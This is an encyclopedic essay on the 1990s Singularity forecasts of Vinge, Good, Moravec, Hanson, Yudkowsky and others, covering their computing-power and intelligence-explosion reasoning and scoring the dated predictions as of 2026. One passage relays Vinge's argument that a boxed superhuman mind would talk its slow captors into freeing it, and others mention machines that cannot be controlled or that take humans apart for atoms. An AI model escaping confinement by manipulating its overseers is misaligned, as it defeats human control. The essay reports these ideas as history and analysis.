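# The 1990s Singularity Predictions, and Why It Is Hard to Forecast What Much More Capable Minds Would Want

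## What the Singularity meant and who was predicting it

The technological Singularity is the predicted creation, through technology, of minds smarter than humans, together with the upheaval that would follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its best-known form in a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Over the next few years a loose circle of computer scientists, philosophers, economists and novelists took it up, many of them on an email list called Extropians. Several expected the Singularity within a few decades. Some also held that nobody living before it could know what the new minds would do or care about.

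### The word before 1993

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because its value goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Vinge found an earlier use of the word about human history in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

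Vinge credited the word "singularity" to von Neumann, but it may have been Ulam's. In his obituary of von Neumann, Ulam uses the word while paraphrasing a conversation about technology. He directly quotes only the sentence before it, in which von Neumann wonders whether humanity's interests may change and its present curiosity about science may cease. Both men would also have known "essential singularity" as a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value without settling on one. Ulam does not explain whether he meant anything so exact, and he does not mention thinking machines.

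In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He devoted much of the paper to a theory of how brain cells hold memories and meanings, because he thought a designer would need to understand more about the brain, or about human thought, than anyone yet did. He favoured building an ultraintelligent machine, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention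 people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Vinge said in a 2001 *Locus* interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published about 900 words on the idea in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole and complained about its effect on his trade. He wrote that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

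Other writers soon used the term more loosely. In a 1989 story, the novelist Marc Stiegler described the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. His definition did not include superhuman minds, which were central to Vinge's. Vinge expected a break because he thought technology would create something smarter than its makers. He told *Locus* that von Neumann's notion was not quite his own, since von Neumann was thinking of technological progress so advanced that its results become unknowable.

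### The paper for NASA

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for the VISION-21 Symposium, sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He let anyone copy the text in full, and he published a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), in the *Whole Earth Review* that winter. Vinge no longer mentioned a black hole. He now described a singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

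He saw four ways in which science might produce superhuman minds:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

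Vinge put "awake" and "wake up" in quotation marks and gave no test for either. The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and in a later reprint Vinge added that the biological one does too, indirectly. He called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure artificial intelligence (AI), because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Some of his suggestions were modest, such as letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. But he also thought the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might bring on the Singularity before anything else.

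Having four routes gave Vinge more confidence that one of them would work, but the routes need not lead to the same sort of mind. A mind that grows out of a person starts with human wants, which a machine built from scratch would not inherit. Vinge wrote that such a machine might turn out more benign than a creature with a core of "fang and talon", because millions of years of evolution have taught people to see competition in a deadly light.

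Vinge argued from the history of life that change would be very fast once such minds existed. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each new design has to be tested in the real world. Humans can test a design in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these mental tests much faster than we do would outpace us in a similar way. They would also drive progress, including progress in making smarter minds, so each round would take less time than the one before. This is Good's explosion again, now supported by an analogy that makes a large jump in speed plausible but does not show how large it would be.

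Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" to distinguish an ordinary human mind running very fast from other kinds of superhuman mind. He introduced it while arguing that nobody could safely keep a superhuman machine locked up. If you were confined to your house, with only a narrow data link to captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, a week for them would be about nineteen thousand years for you. Sooner or later you would come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. An upload, meaning a human mind copied into a computer and run there, would qualify as weakly superhuman if the computer were fast enough.

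"Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, which speed alone does not produce. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at one human insight. He allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the answer. He could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he expected such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. Most speculation about superintelligence (minds far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) seemed to him to assume weak superhumanity, and he thought better guesses would come from thinking about the strong kind.

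This difference matters for forecasting what a mind would want. A fast upload, a human mind copied onto a computer and sped up, would at least start out wanting what that person wanted. But if a person grew into a strongly superhuman mind, knowing what they had wanted might not help the forecast for long. Vinge doubted that such a mind would keep much fellow-feeling with the person it had been.

### The people who took it up

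The Extropians list drew transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. The best known of them was the philosopher Max More. By 1994 enthusiasm for the Singularity was common enough that a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* mocked it as an illness whose sufferers talk about it excitedly and see no point in working in a "doomed" industry like microelectronics.

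Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988), which Vinge relied on for the steady growth of computing power. Moravec later wrote a short mathematical piece, "Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity". Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, listed it on his *Transhuman Page* as showing that a singularity appears under fairly broad assumptions about accelerating growth. The Australian writer Damien Broderick brought the idea to a general audience in *The Spike* (1997), named after the shape an exponential curve makes on a graph. Nick Bostrom, a young philosopher, compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

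Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, later became the most famous forecaster of the Singularity, with his own version of it. He bases it on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Sandberg (2009) describes it in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produces more capable methods, which are used to create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. When one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. He predicts that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold "by merging with the intelligence we have created", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

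The economist Robin Hanson thought these discussions wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Moravec, Bostrom and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks in September, anyone could join the argument on the Extropians list.

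Hanson also invited Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians that he had borrowed a collection of Vinge's stories from the library and come across a passage about the world passing beyond human understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

### Several claims under one word

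These people used "singularity" in different senses. In his comment for Hanson's exchange, Bostrom separated three claims. "Verticality" is the claim that change will become extremely fast, "Superintelligence" that minds far beyond ours will exist, and "Unpredictability" that people beforehand cannot know what comes after. If very fast change and superintelligence both arrived but the world afterwards turned out to be fairly predictable, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another.

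The claims can be true independently of each other. Change could be fast enough to overwhelm the public, as in Stiegler's scenario, without superintelligence. Superintelligence could also come slowly, if each improvement proved harder to find than the last and machines took decades to go from human ability to something far beyond it. Writers call this a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, the same transition takes hours or months.

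Yudkowsky's early argument for a fast Singularity shows how much such a prediction assumes. Chalmers (2016) quotes it from a 1996 article and traces the reasoning to a 1985 paper by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The argument starts from the premise that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once machines as clever as people do that work, and run on the faster computers themselves, each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the one before. The first takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so on paper the speed becomes infinite four years after machines reach human level. This assumes that the doublings can continue forever and that each takes the same amount of thought as the last. Chalmers also points out that an explosion of speed is logically independent of an explosion of intelligence. Speed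 alone would give only what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

Sandberg made a division of his own in the 1990s, which Broderick reported in Hanson's exchange. In the "transcension" people become more than human, through augmentation or uploading, and turn into something wholly different. The "prediction horizon" is only a date after which present-day people can no longer foresee or understand much of what happens. It is a fact about the observer, and it could hold even if nobody transcended anything. The "inflexion point" is the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow. In Sandberg's 2009 paper it comes with an equation for the growth of knowledge X towards some ceiling K:

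X′ = r(K − X)X

While X is small, growth is nearly exponential. The rate X′ peaks when X reaches half of K, and progress then slows towards a halt. A person living through the steep part might easily mistake it for the start of an explosion. By 2009 Sandberg could list nine meanings of "Singularity", including progress that becomes literally infinite, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible. He remarked that Vinge's essay uses several of them.

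In a message that Hanson (1998) quoted to the list in *Singularity*, Vinge reduced his idea to two claims, which was less than his critics expected him to keep. The first was that superhuman intelligence looks plausible after some more years of technical progress, and the second was that the progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson was exasperated that the concept no longer included Vinge's dramatic opinions on how soon the change would come and how fast it would go. But the narrower version returns to what Vinge had cared about since 1983, smarter minds and the trouble people would have understanding what those minds did.

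### Final and instrumental goals

Asking what such minds would want requires distinguishing final goals from instrumental ones. An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to bring about something else. Suppose a woman saves money each month for a train ticket to see her sister. The money and the ticket are instrumental goals, and she would no longer need the ticket if her sister came to her. Seeing her sister is a final goal if she would still want it even if it led to nothing further. A neighbour who knew only that she was saving could not tell whether she wanted to visit a sister, pay off a debt or take a holiday.

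The believers of the 1990s already disagreed about what the minds they expected would ultimately want. Good hoped for a docile machine. Vinge answered that people could no more use such a machine as their tool than a rabbit can use a person. Yudkowsky was at first certain that "the Powers", his name for the new minds, would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. By September 1998 he was still sure they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". All three accepted that minds far beyond the human were possible, but this left open what such minds would want and whether anyone could predict it.

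## How the forecasters arrived at their dates

Most of the dates proposed in the 1990s came from trends in computing power. Forecasters estimated how much computing the human brain does, then extended the hardware trend to the date when machines would match it. They needed a further argument to predict how soon minds far more capable than human ones would follow, usually that clever machines would speed up the design of their successors.

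### Catching up with the brain

The hardware calculation fits on one line:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(gap)

The gap is the brain's computing power divided by the computer's, and log₂ of the gap is the number of doublings needed to close it. For example, a computer with one-eighth of the brain's computing power needs three doublings.

Vinge reported estimates of the gap between computers and the brain from a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992. A minority of the participants thought the largest computers of that year were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap closes after about ten doublings, in 2007, and a gap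 of ten billion closes after about 33, in 2042. The estimates differ by a factor of ten million, but the dates are only 35 years apart because each factor of ten adds about five years.

The method therefore tolerates large errors about the brain, as long as the hardware trend continues. The formula gives 2042, but Vinge did not forecast that date because he did not think the trend would continue for 50 years without automated design work. If the gap really was ten orders of magnitude, he expected people to be unable to automate that work, so hardware progress would begin levelling off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come.

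Most of the participants agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away, between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 lies just inside that, and he said he based it largely on the hardware trend. He expected tricky software and many false starts to delay self-aware machines until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain, but he did not estimate the length of the delay.

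Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls that he first compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, and got about a trillion operations per second. AI researchers were then using machines that did about a million, and people thought his estimate horribly pessimistic. When he wrote it up in 1974, the cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate a millionfold gap would take thirty years to close, but Moravec thought connecting a million cheap processors might close it sooner. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from 1978, he concluded that electronics could close the gap in ten years.

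In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations per second. If computing power per dollar kept growing at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. The dates are about 20 years apart because the supercomputer costs ten thousand times as much, which is equivalent to about 13 doublings in computing power per dollar at 18 months each. Two people could therefore agree on how much computing power a brain requires and how fast prices would fall, yet disagree by two decades because they expected different levels of spending. Grace (2015) lists likely spending among the quantities needed for such a forecast, along with the price of hardware, the rate at which that price falls and the amount of hardware needed to match a brain.

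Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, derived a still higher figure from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends the brain about a million signals about edges and motion, roughly ten times per second. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection. A program that did the retina's job would therefore need

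1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (one MIPS is a million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The weak point is the multiplication, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain's computing power to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and a different guess would have supported a different figure for the brain.

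Moravec's total also allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he says is probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating the needs of efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom used an upper bound of 10¹⁷ operations per second, in case a program must simulate every neuron individually. That is a thousand times Moravec's total, which adds ten doublings.

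Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human rose tenfold. At a steady 18 months per doubling, this should have delayed his date by five years. But he moved the date for cheap machines from 2030 to the 2020s, because he now believed that the trend itself was speeding up. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns would later make this shortening a general rule. The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. The self-driving Navlab van had about 100 MIPS, a millionth of Moravec's human figure, so it was 20 doublings short. Counting from 1998, computers would close that gap in 2018 with yearly doublings, in 2028 at 18 months per doubling, and in 2038 at two years.

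Moravec trusted the curve because experts had wrongly announced its end before. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that chips could not shrink much further once their details approached 3 micrometres. Research laboratories already had solutions, and progress sped up. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, he expected the same outcome. This is a fair argument against any particular warning, but it does not show that chips can keep shrinking indefinitely.

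Even a computer with the power of a brain needs a program. Moravec argued that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. For example, good programs for reading printed text appeared when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces followed once they passed 100 MIPS. In a published exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson asked whose computers mattered. He argued that if the median researcher's machine sets the pace, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers would speed up the field. Moravec held that the pioneers of AI had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious surface of human thought, since most intuitive ability is unconscious and takes trillions of operations per second. This would explain why early AI disappointed people, but forecasters can't use it to work out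 how many years after the hardware the right program will come.

### Hanson's economic route to 2150

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, reached a much later date by extending a trend in saving and investment. Computing power was then doubling about every two years, while consumption per person had doubled only about every 35 years. Hanson asked what it would take for the whole economy to grow as fast as computing.

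His model starts from the fact that people want a reward for waiting. They will invest at a market return r only if

r = p + ag

where p is the rate at which they discount the future (about 3% a year), g is the growth of consumption per head, and a is their aversion to risk (about 1). An investor also keeps only part of what a project produces, since other people may copy an invention, for example. If A is the total return and i the fraction the investor gets, then r = iA. Finally, total growth depends on how much capital people use to make more capital. If that share is s and population grows at rate n, then g + n = sA.

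Set a to 1 and write σ for s/i, which is saving relative to the share of the return that investors keep. The three equations then combine into

g + n = σ(p − n)/(1 − σ)

With Hanson's figures for 1995 (σ = 0.68, n = 1.4%), this gives total growth of 3.4% a year, as it should. With everything else the same, growth would be about 14% a year at σ = 0.9 and about 158% at σ = 0.99. As σ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and growth increases without limit.

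Hanson estimated that σ was 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995, a rise of about 0.2 percentage points per year. If that trend continued, σ would get close to 100% around 2150. Bostrom, commenting on the paper, pointed out that this extrapolation rests on three data points if one excludes a fourth, for 1750, which Hanson called very crude. He also suggested that people might save more because life had become less risky. Hanson did not dispute that the extrapolation was especially problematic, and said he did not expect finer data to keep supporting a straight line.

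The year 2150 therefore deserves little weight. The model is more useful for explaining why one invention rarely speeds up a whole economy. In Hanson's slow-growth mode, an invention has to raise the return on the worst project that anyone still thinks worth funding, so it must improve nearly every kind of capital. Whatever improves most slowly limits the gain. For example, almost free electricity generation would have only a minor effect in the short term, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting the electricity. Cheaper computers likewise help less when it still takes years to train people who understand both computers and the business using them.

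Yudkowsky's own guess in 1998 was the same as Vinge's. He also had T-shirts that said "Singularity 2005", but he called that a target date and not a prediction, since the Singularity would come when people made it. The various dates refer to rather different events:

| Forecaster | Basis | Date | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1978 | Progress in electronics | Within ten years | Hardware matches the brain |
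| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power per dollar | Before 2010; by 2030 | A $10 million machine matches it; a $1,000 machine does |
| Vinge, 1993 | Mostly the hardware trend | 2005 to 2030 | Superhuman intelligence |
| Moravec, 1998 | Computing power per dollar | 2020s | Cheap machines match the brain |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | His own guess | 2005 to 2030 | The Singularity |
| Hanson, 1998 | Saving and investment | About 2150 | Extremely fast economic growth |

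### Machines that design faster machines

Moravec had already noticed a mild kind of feedback. As workstations replaced drafting boards and software took over more of the design work, the time to bring a new generation of computers to market fell from two years at the beginning of the 1980s to less than nine months. Yudkowsky took the idea to its limit with a series in which the designers are themselves programs and successive doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years, for a total of four years.

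One can write the general case as an equation. Let I be the ability of the machines, and suppose that it determines how fast they improve:

dI/dt = k·I^(1+a)

Here k sets the pace, and a (which has nothing to do with Hanson's risk aversion) says how the *percentage* rate of improvement changes as the machines get better. If a is zero, that rate is constant and ability doubles at regular intervals, as computing power roughly did. If a is negative, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If a is positive, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed factor, and I reaches infinity after a time

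t = 1/(a·k·I₀^a)

where I₀ is the starting level. Yudkowsky's series corresponds to a = 1, because a machine that is twice as fast does twice as much thinking per year, and each year of thinking brings the same percentage gain. If the machines could install every small improvement at once, instead of waiting for a full doubling, the infinity would come after 2.9 years instead of 4.

No real quantity would become infinite, and Vinge said several times in his replies to Hanson's commentators that he did not mean that anything would. The sign of *a* still matters because it determines whether progress keeps speeding up until some outside limit stops it, runs at a steady rate, or slows down.

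In the exchange he organised, Hanson mainly objected that people make the easiest improvements first. Students become better at learning as they learn, but teachers start with the most valuable ideas and the gains from schooling eventually fall off. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain practice. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century as the world found better ways to think and teach, but they had risen at a steady rate.

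Yudkowsky's series shows how much this objection matters. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much thought as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 … years, and the sum still converges, but to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much thought, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. If each takes three times as much, the doublings take 2, 3, 4.5 … years, and progress slows down. Hanson's objection therefore prevents the sum from converging only if each doubling takes at least twice as much thought as the one before. In 1998 neither side had a measurement of how quickly improvements got harder.

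The history of computers offered some evidence, but Hanson and Moravec read it differently. Hanson said that computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of chips, because the design problems had become harder too. Moravec thought the doubling time had fallen from about 24 months to about 12. But while the growth rate doubled, computing power doubled roughly a dozen times, which makes a only about 1/12. Even that may exaggerate the feedback, because the industry was also attracting far more people and money.

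Such a fit deserves little trust. With a = 1/12, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last. Starting from a one-year doubling in 1998, an endless series of doublings would take only about 18 years in total, so even this slight acceleration implies infinitely fast computers in about 2016, which Moravec did not predict.

Yudkowsky himself later asked how much computers help the people who design them. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he imagined that engineers at the chip maker Intel could use only 1998-era computers, and asked how much this would delay the next generation of chips. He then imagined that they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, and asked how much Moore's law would speed up. He admitted that he could not answer, but he thought it would be badly wrong to say that progress in the first case would drop back to its 1998 level. If that is right, a good part of the engineers'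 productivity comes from something other than the speed of their machines, such as what they have learned, and one cannot simply assume a = 1.

### More's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Max More doubted two parts of the rapid scenario. He thought people would eventually build AI as intelligent as a human, but he saw no reason why it should then quickly make itself far more intelligent. Humans already have that level of intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. More also thought the world would respond slowly even to a superintelligence, which would have to wait for experimental results, raise money, and work with companies and people who keep to their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected a surge over years or decades, perhaps centuries, with no sudden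 break.

The series can be adjusted to include waiting. Suppose that 18 months of the first two years are spent thinking and six months building a factory, which faster thought does not shorten. The doublings then take 24, 15, 10½ and 8¼ months, and so on. They approach six months but never drop below it, so progress never becomes infinitely fast. It would still end up almost four times as fast as it began. More's argument is therefore much stronger against a transformation in days than against one in a decade or two.

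In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about the jump past human level the best objection anyone had raised. He answered it with a model that does not rely on regular doublings. In this model, a machine's intelligence depends on its *power* (the hardware it has) and its *efficiency* (how well its program uses that hardware). A more intelligent machine can make its program more efficient, which raises its intelligence again. If each round brings a smaller gain than the last, the process dies out and the machine is stuck at a bottleneck, but if the gains are large enough to sustain one another, its intelligence takes off.

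Yudkowsky conceded that human beings might be evidence for a bottleneck. They all have roughly the same intelligence, so it would be reasonable to guess that machines will stop at that level too. But he argued that this is weak evidence about a mind that can rewrite itself, because people do not wire their own brains. Genes and the growth of nerve cells do that, through a process much less intelligent than the person it produces. An AI with human abilities would also have advantages over people, such as being able to examine a million chess positions in the time a person takes to wonder where to put the queen, or to perceive program code as directly as we see shapes.

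He expected machines to get stuck earlier, when they could tune parts of their program but did not understand its overall design. After that he expected a sharp jump past human ability. He allowed that a machine might still stall at the human level if its hardware was slightly too weak, and guessed that such a stall would last ten years at most.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI *must* stop near human level. It doesn't show that AI won't stop there, because Yudkowsky had no figures for how much efficiency a given amount of intelligence adds, and he said repeatedly that More could be right. As for the slow outside world, Yudkowsky expected the jump to end at an intelligence high enough to build its own infrastructure quickly, using nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule). More had said that physical change would take time unless advanced nanotechnology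 and robotics came first. They disagreed about whether a very clever machine without those tools could quickly get them.

### Why Vinge expected a fast change

Vinge still based his case for speed on his comparison with evolution, in which testing ideas in the mind more quickly brings faster progress. In his 1998 replies, he called extremely rapid change a plausible side effect of superintelligence and said he believed this mostly by analogy with earlier progress.

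In a post to the Extropians list, Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors that do the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran no faster. Over the past century, he added, computer processors had become enormously faster, but the rate of progress had not increased much, at least as economists measure it, by the growth of world output.

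In the discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney, a member of the list, replied that there might be a threshold, and that computers might so far have been too weak to contribute much. He said their total power would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades, and if programs were as good at solving problems as people are, the world's ability to solve problems might then grow as fast as its computing power. Hanson granted that this was plausible, but said it would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, which he was not sure was fast enough for Vinge. That would still be about ten times as fast as the world economy was growing.

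Vinge was less certain than his reputation suggested. On 15 September 1998 he told the list how he would bet, while calling it foolish to bet at all. From most to least likely, his scenarios were:

1. A very hard takeoff, arising from huge numbers of small computers linked together.
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond ordinary software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Two possibilities tied for third place: Intelligence Amplification, and a gentle transition he called "Metaman", in which people and their machines gradually come to form a single large organism.

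Vinge's second choice was the opposite of his first. To explain it, he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubled every two years, software would improve by the same small amount every two years, and large projects would keep failing because of their complexity. He did not claim that this was true, and admitted that he had no way to measure software's effectiveness. He suggested watching how people build large systems. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers still specified everything exactly, but would expect the Singularity if the most powerful systems came to resemble living things, with behaviour that nobody had fully specified. He hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer.

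### Putting a number on the feedback

People have measured something like Vinge's logarithm in chess. On its blog, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the strength of chess programs since the 1980s in Elo points, the standard rating of players. The ratings rise along a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power grew exponentially and the algorithms improved at a similar pace. If other abilities behave this way, a machine would get only a fixed gain each time it doubled its resources, which would count against an intelligence explosion.

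But the shape of the line depends on the scale. A player 100 Elo points ahead should win about 64% of the time, so every 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. The same chess programs improve exponentially when plotted by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what Hanson's diminishing returns are measured in.

It is easier to measure how much better software becomes when people put more work into it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes this approach, and asks whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. Call the returns R, the number of times software doubles in performance when the total research put into it doubles. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that software twice as good does twice as much research in a year. Then the exponent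 in the earlier equation is

a = 1 − 1/R

If R is 2, a is ½ and software improves faster than exponentially. If R is 1, a is zero and software improves at a steady exponential rate. If R is ½, performance rises in a straight line, even though the software doing the research keeps getting better. Hanson's objection that improvements get harder then amounts to the claim that R is below 1, which researchers can test against the history of particular programs.

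The equation counts only the work of thinking up improvements. Forethought also raises the possibility that finding better algorithms takes fast-growing computing power, since researchers have to test their ideas. If the supply of chips did not keep up, AI researchers would then spend more and more of their time waiting for experiments to finish. The chip supply could therefore limit the pace of progress even if R were above 1, much as the factory does in More's version of the series.

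## How the dated predictions have turned out

Nobody had built a superintelligence by October 2026, so forecasts that one would exist by an earlier date did not come true. Good, for example, thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the twentieth century ended. Other forecasts are still open, and a few could never have been proved wrong. The table includes several dates from *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a long proposal for bringing the Singularity about.

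| Forecast | Due | Result by October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1978: hardware matches the brain | 1988 | Failed, by his own later estimates |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence | March 2023 | Failed on the ordinary reading |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | End of 2030 | Open |
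| Yudkowsky, 1998: superhuman AI within five years of starting a huge project | No date | Untested |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: self-improving AI | 2005 or 2010 | Missed, but this was a target |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: AI if nobody makes a special effort | 2020 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology, with 95% confidence | 2020 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1998: cheap hardware matches the brain | 2029 | Roughly met, by his figure for the brain |
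| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998: superhuman AI | About 2033 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: uploading | 2040 | Open |
| Hanson, 1998: extremely fast economic growth | About 2150 | Open |

### Vinge's two deadlines

Vinge opened his paper by claiming that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly after. He gave the paper in March 1993, so the thirty years ran out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. METR is an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can handle. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives GPT-4 a "time horizon" of 3.5 minutes, meaning that it would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long.

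Vinge's prediction could still prove right if "means" covers only the hardware and the basic method. If a descendant of GPT-4 became superhuman in 2028, the means would in some sense have existed in 2023. But on that reading, nobody could have checked the prediction in 2023, when it came due.

His second claim is easier to score. Vinge set fixed limits of 2005 and 2030 because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge was right about 2005. The 2030 limit is still four years away, and missing it would not quite refute him, because he said only that he would be surprised, without saying how much. He might, for example, have given a later date a 20% chance.

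In autumn 2026 the leading AI systems beat almost everyone at some kinds of intellectual work and still fall short at others. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5% of the original FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. The outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a corrected set. AI systems have done less well at open-ended research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had first worked on the questions rejected both results.

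People may also disagree about whether the Singularity has happened, so anyone who scores Vinge's prediction in 2031 will first have to choose a definition. In the 1998 discussion among Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argued that companies were already superhuman minds, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Vinge listed a scenario in which the Singularity either doesn't happen or "is not recognizable".

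### Yudkowsky's targets and guesses

Yudkowsky wrote that a self-improving AI should be ready by 2010, and preferably by 2005, but he said this was not the most likely date. He wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, because he expected military nanotechnology to cause a war that might kill everyone. The date was a deadline, so missing it shows that the project was late or the deadline was too early, and is only weak evidence about his skill as a forecaster.

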